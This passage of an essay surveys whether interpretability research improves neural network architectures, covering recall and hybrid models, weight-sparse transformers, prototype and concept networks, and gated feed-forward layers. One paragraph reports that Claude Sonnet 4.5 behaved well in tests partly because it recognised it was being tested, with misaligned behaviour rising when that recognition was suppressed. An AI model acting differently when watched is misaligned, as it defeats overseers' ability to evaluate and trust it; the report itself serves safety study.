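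The 82% figure is rough. Individual estimates for H3, Hyena and RWKV range from 66% to 100%, and for one Hyena model the paper gives 98%, but its published losses imply about two thirds. Even so, recall clearly explains most of the difference.

This was surprising because gated convolutions had passed the recall tests. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues concluded that the tests were too easy, with a tiny vocabulary and a single question in a fixed place. Real text requires many lookups at unpredictable distances, so they proposed a version with several questions:

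A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The answer for A is nine tokens back, and the answer for B is fifteen tokens back. Attention finds both by matching content. A convolution applies the same weights to every text, so it needs separate capacity for each distance that might occur. In experiments with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, attention solved the task with vectors of 64 numbers at every length up to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

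The proposed fix was to add attention in three layers of a gated convolution model, mostly at positions that need recall. The table shows the results for models with about 360 million parameters.

| Model | Overall perplexity | Perplexity on recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Gated convolution | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| with attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| with attention at tokens that occurred earlier | 9.54 | 2.35 |
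| with attention at 256 positions that the model selects | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| with attention at all positions | 8.59 | 1.95 |

This is a good test of whether recall causes the gap. If it does, attention at repeated tokens should close most of the gap, and attention at random positions should not. Both predictions held. In models about half this size, each of the two informed ways of choosing positions closed 97% of the overall gap.

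Recall explains why models without attention fall behind, but it doesn't explain the last row, where the mixed model with attention at all positions in three layers beat the transformer by 0.85 points while using 18% less computation. The two were practically equal on recall tokens, so the advantage must come from other tokens.

### Screening designs on small tasks

*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called mechanistic architecture design, or MAD, which tests ideas first on six small tasks that take minutes each, to avoid a full training run for every idea. Three of the tasks are forms of recall. One is the version with several questions, one has keys and values that span several tokens, and one mixes in irrelevant tokens. The other three tasks are copying selected tokens in order, memorising fixed facts, and compressing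 a sequence into a single vector. The compression task also comes from interpretability research, which had found that early layers often gather information from several tokens into one.

Poli and colleagues tested 21 two-block architectures in this way, giving the same amount of memory to all those with fixed memory. Architectures that alternated two kinds of layer scored 8.1% higher on average than those with one kind. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to test whether the scores were predictive.

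Within one family of architectures, the small tasks predicted performance at scale well. Successive versions of Hyena added heads, attention layers and expert subnetworks, and their perplexity at scale fell nearly linearly as their average score on the small tasks rose. The tasks also correctly predicted how Mamba, a newer state space model, would compare with a version that included attention. Across families the relationship was noisier. The memorisation task did not predict performance at scale, probably because all the architectures did about equally well on it. Rankings also changed when the models read text byte by byte, where even models without attention beat the transformer.

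Most of the Hyena improvements were kinds that researchers already expected to help, so the experiment is better evidence that small tasks can recover a known ranking than that they can find a new one. The small tasks also didn't show what share of the layers should be attention. Poli and colleagues learned from the large training runs that it should be about 25%.

A small task is useful for screening candidate architectures only if it is hard enough to separate them. H3 scored 99.8% on associative recall in 2022, but in a 2025 experiment with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192, it gave the right answer a probability of at most 2%.

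### Similar scores from different mechanisms

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, whose first author is a different Arora. They wanted to know how each architecture recalls, as well as how often it succeeds. They trained two-layer models, then replaced the key in a sequence so that the model could no longer answer, for example by changing the first A in "A 4 B 3 C 6 A" to another letter. They then restored the original activity between the two layers at a single position.

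In a model with induction heads, the link between A and 4 is stored at the 4 at this stage, so restoring that position should recover the answer. If the first layer has already moved the answer to the final A, only restoring the final A should help. The table gives the probability of the right answer for models with vectors of 256 numbers. DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that corrects old entries as it writes new ones, and Based alternates linear attention with short convolutions.

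| Architecture | Original | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The architectures divide clearly by mechanism. Attention and Based store the link between key and value at the value, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena do all of the recall in the first layer. These accounts fit the narrow definition of mechanistic understanding because each predicts which repair will work.

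Mamba applies a short convolution over four tokens before each of its state space layers. Arora, Rathi and colleagues shortened this convolution and found that Mamba failed at recall unless it spanned at least two tokens. Interventions inside the layer showed that recall needs the convolution because it carries information about a key forward to a nearby token, much as the earlier attention head does in a transformer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the information arrived one token later than expected, at the next key. They concluded from this that Mamba performs induction after all. That conclusion relies on a broader definition of induction than the one used for the table, so whether Mamba and attention use the same mechanism depends partly on the definition.

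In a harder task, keys and values come from a nested grammar and need not be adjacent. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size but still used its own recall mechanism, so the difference could not be seen from the score. Without its short convolution, Mamba still learned this task, but it switched to storing the link between key and value at the value, as attention does. Mamba therefore needs the convolution for only some kinds of recall.

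The useful lesson for a designer is to include a short convolution, though removing it and measuring the score would have shown the same thing. Hyena also has one and still does badly. The interventions explained what the convolution does, but Arora, Rathi and colleagues did not use the explanation to build a better layer. They also worked only with small models and artificial tasks.

### Hybrids in 2026

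Hybrid models combine attention with fixed-memory layers, and theory now gives reasons to prefer them. Cooper and colleagues study tasks in which a model must find a small instruction in a long text and then look something up. They prove that a model with only fixed memory needs a large state for some of these tasks, and that a model with limited-range attention needs that range to grow with the length of the text. They also construct small hybrids that solve two such tasks, using a state space layer as the fixed memory to extract the instruction and attention to do the lookup. In their experiments, trained hybrids outperformed pure models with up to six times as many parameters.

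A construction of this kind proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) studied what models with about 150 million parameters learn in training. In one task, the model saw a pair of tokens and had to return the three tokens that had followed it earlier. Hybrids learned this from fewer examples than transformers, and needed about a tenth as many as pure state space models. After training on sequences of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids also performed best on longer ones. One attention block after every four Mamba blocks was enough to improve dramatically on Mamba alone.

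The other task asked for the position of a token in a sequence of 200. The transformer learned it from about 7 million examples and the hybrids from about 12 million, while the pure state space models had not learned it after 20 million. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that models with state space layers represent neighbouring positions by similar vectors, arranged in a spiral, and suggest that this slows their learning, though they did not test the idea by intervening. The two tasks sound almost alike but favour different architectures, so "good at recall" is too coarse a description to guide design.

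Olmo Hybrid is the best comparison at scale. Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, started from Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters. A quarter of its layers attended to the whole text and the rest only to the last 4,096 tokens. They replaced the latter with Gated DeltaNet, which updates its memory by

M(new) = αM(old)(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

The network computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, for each token. α makes old entries fade, and the term with β removes some of what the memory holds under the key k before the layer adds the new value. In the earlier example, M was (4, 3) before the layer stored 6 under C. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the update gives about (4.7, 3.7). Reading with C then returns exactly 6, and reading with A returns about 4.7 instead of 8.2.

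When β is larger, the update can swap two entries, which matters for tasks that require tracking a changing state. Merrill and colleagues describe a program that swaps several variables many times and then uses one of them to pick an item from a long list. A transformer of fixed depth cannot follow arbitrarily many swaps if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, and a model with fixed memory cannot hold an arbitrarily long list. They prove that a hybrid of the two can do both.

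Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. More than half of that gain came from a different method of extending the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower than Olmo 3.

The scores are good evidence for hybrids but weaker evidence for the theory. The theory's main example is running code, yet Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code after the main phase of training (17.1 against 19.6) and only slightly higher after the next phase (32.9 against 32.1). Its clearest gains were on multiple-choice questions. Merrill and colleagues also argue that a more expressive architecture should learn unrelated tasks faster, but the link between the proof and the scores is indirect.

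### What hybrids owe to interpretability

Hybrids are now common among large open models. Merrill and colleagues list Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, among others. Kimi K3 mixes linear and softmax attention in almost the same three-to-one ratio as Olmo Hybrid.

The obvious reason to remove attention from most layers is to save memory and time, and designers can do this without knowing anything about induction heads. At the sizes Merrill and colleagues give, a model that replaces three quarters of its full attention layers saves nearly three quarters of the memory for keys and values. Fu and colleagues' larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

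Designers keep attention in the remaining layers for recall; if efficiency were all that mattered, they would have removed it everywhere. Merrill and colleagues cite the research on induction heads and *Zoology* when they explain why recurrent models need some attention, so this research influenced at least their work. *Zoology* also showed designers that they should measure recall, which ordinary perplexity had hidden by averaging over all tokens. Associative recall is still a standard test for new layers. In November 2026, Dennis and colleagues used it to test a layer that stores each value in a numbered cell and looks it up directly.

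Interpretability had less influence on the form of the hybrids. The three-to-one ratio matches the 25% that Poli and colleagues found by training hundreds of models. Merrill and colleagues chose Gated DeltaNet for its ability to track state and its training results. Designers could have discovered by trial alone that a few attention layers help, because the perplexity of Fu and colleagues' hybrids showed it immediately. Interpretability explained why layers that use less compute than attention need to be supplemented with it, and made the search more systematic, but it probably did not determine the final designs.

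### Whether to publish such findings

People who worry about the risks of advanced AI want interpretability to make AI systems safer, but anyone can use a published finding to design better architectures and make those systems more powerful. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, set out this concern and collected responses from researchers. It cited two recent papers on new capabilities whose authors had confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation, a description that fits both H3 and Hyena.

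As a compromise, the post proposed that researchers first show work with a high potential for capabilities to a small circle of trusted people, and publish everything else widely. It also acknowledged that most progress had come from "high-level insights and trial and error" and that interpretability had contributed very little. But this was limited comfort, because as interpretability became more useful for safety, it would probably become more useful for capabilities too.

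A contributor named Lucius thought that to align a language model properly, researchers would need to understand it well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He thought this understanding would probably also bring large gains in capability, because he saw little sign that existing architectures, which designers had found mostly by guesswork, were close to the best possible. He wanted researchers to set up secure ways of sharing results before they needed them. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, favoured a large community that shares its work only among its members and promises not to use it for capabilities.

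Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, disagreed. He took direct effects like those of induction heads seriously, but thought that trying to foresee indirect ones would paralyse the field. He also thought that research that is harmful to publish is usually not worth doing, and that secrecy would hold back a field that needs many more people. Stephen Casper pointed out that making a network more interpretable usually makes it less capable, which is a reason to publish such work.

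The discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* was largely about how many people work on interpretability compared with capabilities. One commenter argued that publishing helps interpretability proportionally more because it has far fewer researchers. Another replied that capabilities researchers also read the papers. He admired the research on transformer circuits but considered it "pretty harmful to publish", because it had inspired work like Hyena and improving models is easier than understanding them. A further reply compared interpretability to software and cars, which became good through thousands of small changes by people who used them. On that view, secrecy does more harm than it would if a single insight could solve the problem.

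*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, takes the opposite view of capability gains from the objection. It recommends looking for methods that lead from analysis to improvement, and cites the study of attention sinks as a success. Both the essay and the objection assume premise 4, that interpretability can improve designs. If that premise is false, there are no such methods to find and, on this ground at least, no reason for secrecy.

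The spread of hybrids since 2023 makes the objection more serious than it was when the best example was a model with 2.7 billion parameters. But keeping induction heads secret would probably not have delayed hybrids much. Associative recall was decades old, the computing demands of attention gave every large developer a reason to look for alternatives, and adding two attention layers was enough to make even a state space model that had almost failed the recall tests perform well.

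## Networks built to be understood

Fu and colleagues built a new layer around a finding about trained transformers. A few teams have worked in the opposite direction, choosing an architecture so that people can read what it learns. A designer could then see how a network works without months of reverse engineering. So far, each of these architectures has lost some accuracy or needed extra computing power, and each is only partly readable.

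### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. Many researchers think that dense networks also represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which they call superposition. Even a complete list of the concepts might not make such a network readable. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, describes "interference weights", which are large connections between concepts that never interact in real text. These connections look like mechanisms but do nothing useful.

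In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make small transformers easier to understand by removing most of their connections during training. They trained the models, which are similar to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they kept a set number of the largest weights in each table, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. If a table held 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 and the quota were two, only 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. The quota starts at all the weights and usually shrinks over the first half of training. A weight set to zero can return if its next update is large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

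The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They gave every node a switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the main vector. A node that is switched off keeps its average value over the training text, whatever the input. A separate round of training then sets the switches to minimise

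task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where the constant c sets the price of a node. The team usually accepted a circuit once its task loss fell to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

### A circuit for closing a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text can open with a single or double quotation mark but must close with the same kind. One sparse model produces the matching closing mark in two steps, using 12 nodes and 9 connections.

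Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects a quotation, since it is positive for either kind of mark. The other classifies the mark and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so the head always attends to an opening mark.

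Suppose the text so far has four tokens and the second contains a single opening mark. If the detector gives that token a matching score of 6 and the others 0, the token receives 99% of the attention weight. With a value of −1 for a single mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs −0.99, which raises the logit of the single closing mark. A double mark, with a value of +1, would produce an output of +0.99 and raise the logit of the double closing mark instead.

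The model still did the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but failed when they removed only the circuit. The description covers only what the circuit's parts do in this task. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes also have other meanings elsewhere in the training text.

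A second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, provides stronger evidence because Gao and colleagues used it to predict a failure. The model marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold between these values separates nested lists from flat ones. But two open brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The researchers confirmed this in the complete model and found that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. As expected, an unmatched bracket in a comment also caused the sparse model to make errors.

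Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked tasks whose circuits looked simple. They could only partly explain the circuit for a third task, which was to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### Capability, circuit size and computing cost

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. If the total number of weights stays fixed, forcing more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the model better, probably because training can choose from more possible connections. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

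Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described keeping larger models readable as a challenge in November 2026.

A bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered weights of a sparse model don't form such blocks. The H100, a widely used chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even special hardware could not close it, because routing each weight separately takes up space on the chip.

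Leo Gao and his coauthors don't propose weight sparsity as a replacement for the dense transformer. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train special models is a downside he accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the sparse models as a step towards explaining larger ones.

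Researchers have trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect.

### Whether the circuits belong to the model

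A small circuit that does the task could be partly a product of the pruning. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse ones usually have smaller circuits. Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit that follows a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", a rule the model had no reason to learn. Pruning produced one with over 95% accuracy and about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she".

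Pruning also found the wrong rule for a real task. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be a pronoun that matches the gender of the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one man and one woman, so choosing the opposite gender to the second name gave the same answer. The complete model was right on 89% of sentences of this kind and on 81% of those where both names had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits almost always failed on the same-gender sentences, so they could not have been working the way the complete model did.

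Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it made them much larger, with around 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The criticism applies to the pruning method and does not settle whether the sparse models themselves are easier to understand. A commenter on Drori's post suggested deleting random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, which makes errors less likely to cancel out by chance.

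In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without pruning. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They counted the rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter.

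On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed. In the fairest comparison, between two of Drori's models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works.

### Prototypes for retinal scans

Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, built a readable network for a medical task, finding drusen, which are small fatty deposits under the retina. Their Proto-BagNet starts with a BagNet, the network that sees only small patches, and compares each 33-pixel patch with ten learned examples called prototypes, five healthy and five diseased. If d is the squared distance between the network's descriptions of the patch and the prototype, their similarity is

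s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is large when d is close to zero and small when d is large. For each prototype the network averages the five best matches in the scan, and these averages determine the diagnosis. Every prototype is a patch from a real training scan, so a doctor can look at it.

An eye specialist could describe all five disease prototypes without seeing the rest of the scan. On 40 scans annotated by a specialist, 84% of the patches that best matched these prototypes contained drusen. An earlier prototype network, ProtoPNet, used a ResNet-50 whose units each take input from a region 427 pixels wide, so its prototypes covered almost the whole retina and explained little.

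The clarity cost some accuracy on the 498 test scans, 248 of which showed drusen.

| Network | Accuracy | Scans with drusen missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 2 |
| BagNet without prototypes | 98.8% | 6 |
| ProtoPNet | 99.8% | 1 |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 15 |

Missing 15 cases instead of two would matter in a clinic, though Djoumessi and colleagues call the results comparable. Most of the drop in performance seems to come from the prototypes and the extra penalties in training, since the BagNet without them did almost as well as ResNet-50.

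Masking everything except the best-matching patches barely changed the network's performance. This was likely, because the network uses only those patches to decide, but it confirms that the highlighted regions are the real evidence. As in the original BagNet, the network's processing within each patch stays opaque, including why it treats two patches as similar. The design also suits drusen unusually well, because they fit inside a 33-pixel patch.

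### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea of readable parts. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts and trained the model to recognise those concepts. The model learns to restore hidden tokens in a text, and it has a layer of concepts just before its output.

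Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, redraws the model as a diagram that translates directly into 33 lines of code. Ordinary transformer layers produce a vector h. The concept layer splits it into

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

and because the last step is linear, each token's logit is the sum of what the parts contribute. In an invented example, the logit for "aspirin" might be 5, with 2.5 from the concept "medicine", 1 from other named concepts, 0.8 from unnamed ones and 0.7 from the remainder. Removing "medicine" would lower it to 2.5.

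The sum is exact, but that is little evidence that the labels are right. In Barbiero's code, the model calculates the remainder by subtracting the concepts from h and then adds them back, so the parts would add up to h even if every label were wrong. Changing a concept and checking the output gives better evidence. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concludes that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors, even when the internal representations were nearly perfect.

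The loss in efficiency is far smaller than for weight-sparse models. The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues found that its effect on performance was small and did not grow across a thousandfold range of compute. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

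The loss in performance is small partly because most of the model is unchanged. The concept layer can show that "medicine" contributed to an answer, but the transformer layers that computed the relevance of "medicine" are as opaque as those in any other model.

### Can people fully explain a dense network?

Since the leading models are dense, the value of sparse ones depends partly on whether dense networks can be understood at all. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao defends the goal of understanding dense networks completely. The best reason is that knowing a network's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what is going on, as a debugger does for a faulty program. The bracket circuit, for example, led researchers to a fault that also exists in dense models. Arora, Wu and colleagues offer some further hope in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.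 They found that a computation in an ordinary language model can be described with as few active neurons as features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a short list of features.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has moved away from seeking complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his team at Google DeepMind recommend choosing a practical problem and measuring progress on it. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving how accurately these reproduced a model's activity, but could not tell what the accuracy scores meant. They learned more from a practical test of whether classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar data better. The team had predicted that they would, but mostly they did not.

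In their example of success, researchers needed only partial understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the pattern of activity associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the pragmatic approach risks keeping only work that beats simpler methods on some measure, whether or not that work explains anything.

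In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that complete explanations exist. They point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. If such a short explanation were accurate, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Any summary would also tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

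The size argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against a long one made of many parts, since engineers maintain programs that no one person could hold in mind. Someone would still have to write and check all the parts, and three circuits that each took a day are a very small start. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

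Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies with a list of counterexamples, including H3 and registers, and argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. Its definition of interpretability is broad enough to include informal experiments guided by intuition, so it would also cover the Qwen team's search for a gate.

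### What would make them better architectures

A readable network that performed as well as an opaque one with the same compute would be a better architecture. Weight-sparse transformers fall far short of this. Steerling-8B is much closer, but it was trained less than the models it is compared with, so the benchmark comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its concept layer. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without the layer, using the same data and compute, and compare benchmark scores.

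The relevant measure of a medical network may be how accurately doctors diagnose when they use it. If seeing the patches helped doctors catch enough of their own mistakes and the network's, Proto-BagNet could be the better choice despite its lower accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues tested whether a specialist could interpret the prototypes, but not whether the prototypes improved anyone's diagnoses.

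A sparse model could also be worth training if it showed how to improve dense ones. The bracket circuit fails because it averages where it should count, and dense models fail on the same inputs. A designer could add an operation that counts, train a dense model with it, and check whether long lists still cause errors. Gao and colleagues did not try this. To support premise 4, the repair would also have to outperform what trial and error could find with the same total compute, including the compute used to train the sparse model.

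## Better designs found by trial, scale and search

Trial and error is a strong alternative to interpretability as a way to improve architectures. Engineers found many parts of current language models by comparing variants and keeping the best one, as the Qwen team did with the gate after attention. The gated feed-forward layer is probably the best example, because the paper that proposed it explicitly offered no explanation of why it works. If architectures usually improve this way, and explanations arrive years later or never, then designers need more trials rather than more understanding, and growing computing power and automated search can supply them.

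### Gated feed-forward layers

In the original transformer, a feed-forward layer multiplies the vector x at each position by a table of weights, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second table:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁)W₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first step with a product of two results, an idea from earlier convolutional language models. In the best-known version, SwiGLU, the layer computes

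FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV)W₂

where Swish(z) = z × σ(z), σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose that for one neuron xW gives 2 and xV gives 3. Swish(2) is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so the neuron outputs 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If xW gives −4 instead, Swish returns −0.07 and the output shrinks to about −0.2. One quantity therefore controls how much of the other gets through, whereas an ordinary neuron only applies a fixed curve to a single sum.

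The gated layer has three tables of weights instead of two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048, which keeps the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The table gives their loss on new text, where lower is better. GELU is a smooth curve similar to Swish.

| Feed-forward layer | Loss |
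|---|---|
| Original | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Sigmoid gate (GLU) | 1.663 |
| Product without any curve | 1.648 |
| Gate that sets negatives to zero (ReGLU) | 1.645 |
| Swish gate (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| GELU gate (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

Changing the activation function alone did not help, but every gated version did. Multiplying two results without any activation function gave about two thirds of the largest gain. SwiGLU lowered perplexity from 5.35 to 5.13, a small improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. In shorter runs, SwiGLU and the original differed by 0.053, while repeated runs of the original typically varied by about 0.005.

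Shazeer offered no explanation and ended the paper with "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

Six years later, the layer is standard. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts SwiGLU as part of the design shared by Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Google's Gemma and T5 v1.1 use the GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

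An explanation has since appeared. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, argue that gating mainly speeds up training. They study a matrix that records how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and it limits how slow training can be:

loss after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting loss

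With κ = 100, this guarantees only that the loss falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps, whereas with κ = 10 the loss is guaranteed to fall below 0.003% of that value. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for n training examples with d entries each, κ grows in proportion to n/d without a gate but only to n/d² with one. In experiments with GPT-2 and vision transformers, gating had little effect on the gap between training and test loss, which fits the idea that gating helps training more than generalization.

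The proof applies to very wide two-layer networks with random inputs, which are very different from language models. Even if the explanation is right, engineers had already used the layer for years without it. This is good evidence against premise 3, that designers need such knowledge.

### Most modifications fail a second test

Judging trial and error by SwiGLU alone would make it look too successful, because that leaves out the changes that failed. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one codebase. They trained each with the same settings and tested it on several language tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Most of the modifications did not help. The table shows a few of the results.

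| Modification | Loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.838 | 71.7 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.5 |
| Switch Transformer, with five times the parameters | 1.758 | 75.4 |
| Evolved Transformer, from an automated search | 1.863 | 73.7 |
| Universal Transformer, which reuses one layer | 2.053 | 70.1 |
| Lightweight convolution instead of attention | 1.989 | 63.1 |
| Fixup | 2.067 | 58.6 |

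Most of the successful changes were small, added parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase. To rule out programming mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the reimplementations were correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer in case it needed different settings. Its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the original transformer's 2.18. They concluded that improvements to the transformer often don't carry over to other code and other tasks.

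This result gives both critics and defenders of trial and error some support. The method had produced dozens of published improvements that other engineers could not rely on, as critics would expect. But Narang and colleagues found this out through better-controlled trials, without explaining any of the modifications. A basis in theory did not guarantee success either, since Fixup, whose starting weights come from an analysis of how gradients grow and vanish, failed, while the unexplained SwiGLU passed easily. The study didn't sort the modifications by whether understanding had inspired them, so it cannot show which source of ideas succeeds more often.

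Zhao and colleagues at Tencent ran a similar test in 2026 with 19 modifications, most of them newer, on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the standard model three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. The standard deviation was about 0.2 points on the average of 12 benchmarks, and they treated gains below about 0.5 points as noise. Six modifications improved scores by more than chance variation would suggest. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Only two modifications remained significant after a correction for this, and training one of them broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

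Softpick, the one that survived, is linked to interpretability because its inventors reported that it eliminates attention sinks. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the layer subtracts 1/n from each of the n softmax weights and sets negative results to zero. If a head faces four equally useless tokens, every weight becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the head can output zero without needing a sink. Studying trained networks would suggest this kind of change. Its benefit was a modest 0.9 points, however, and at 3 billion parameters it ranked sixth of the seven successful candidates. A gate after attention, which addresses the same problem, made no clear difference here, but the training texts were only 1,024 tokens long, and the Qwen team had seen the gate's largest gains on much longer ones.

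Comparing designs by loss alone can miss a large difference in benchmark accuracy. In one case, replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

### Convolution and attention on equal terms

Image classification also suggests that architecture, and so any insight into it, matters less than people assume. The vision transformers that overtook CNNs around 2021 had newer training recipes and often more data, as well as attention, which many researchers credited for their success.

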